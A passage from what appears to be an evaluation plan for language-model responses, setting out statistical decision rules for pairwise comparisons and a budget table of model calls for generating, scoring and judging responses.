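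The evaluator reports a difference if the 95% interval excludes 50%, and equivalence if the 90% interval lies between 47% and 53%. If both are true, the gain is real but too small to matter. If neither is true, the study is inconclusive. Chandrahas's evalci library can run the paired test from a table of results for each prompt. For the 2024 prompts, the intervals should come from resampling whole topics.

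| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Generate 16 responses to each prompt | 16,000 |
| Score each response nine times | 144,000 |
| Compare about 400 pairs, two judges, both orders | 1,600 |
| Null test, about 500 pairs, one judge, both orders | 1,000 |
| Total | 162,600 |

Scoring the candidates accounts for 89% of the calls, so adding a third grading judge would raise the total by only 0.5%. Using four sampled judgments instead of eight would cut the total to 98,600 calls. If half the error is per-call noise, this would keep more than 80% of the predicted gain. An evaluator who also wants an ordinary v2.0 score can compare the responses selected for that version's 500 prompts with o3-mini's answers. This takes about 1,400 more verdicts, but the detectable difference on those prompts would still be about 4 points.
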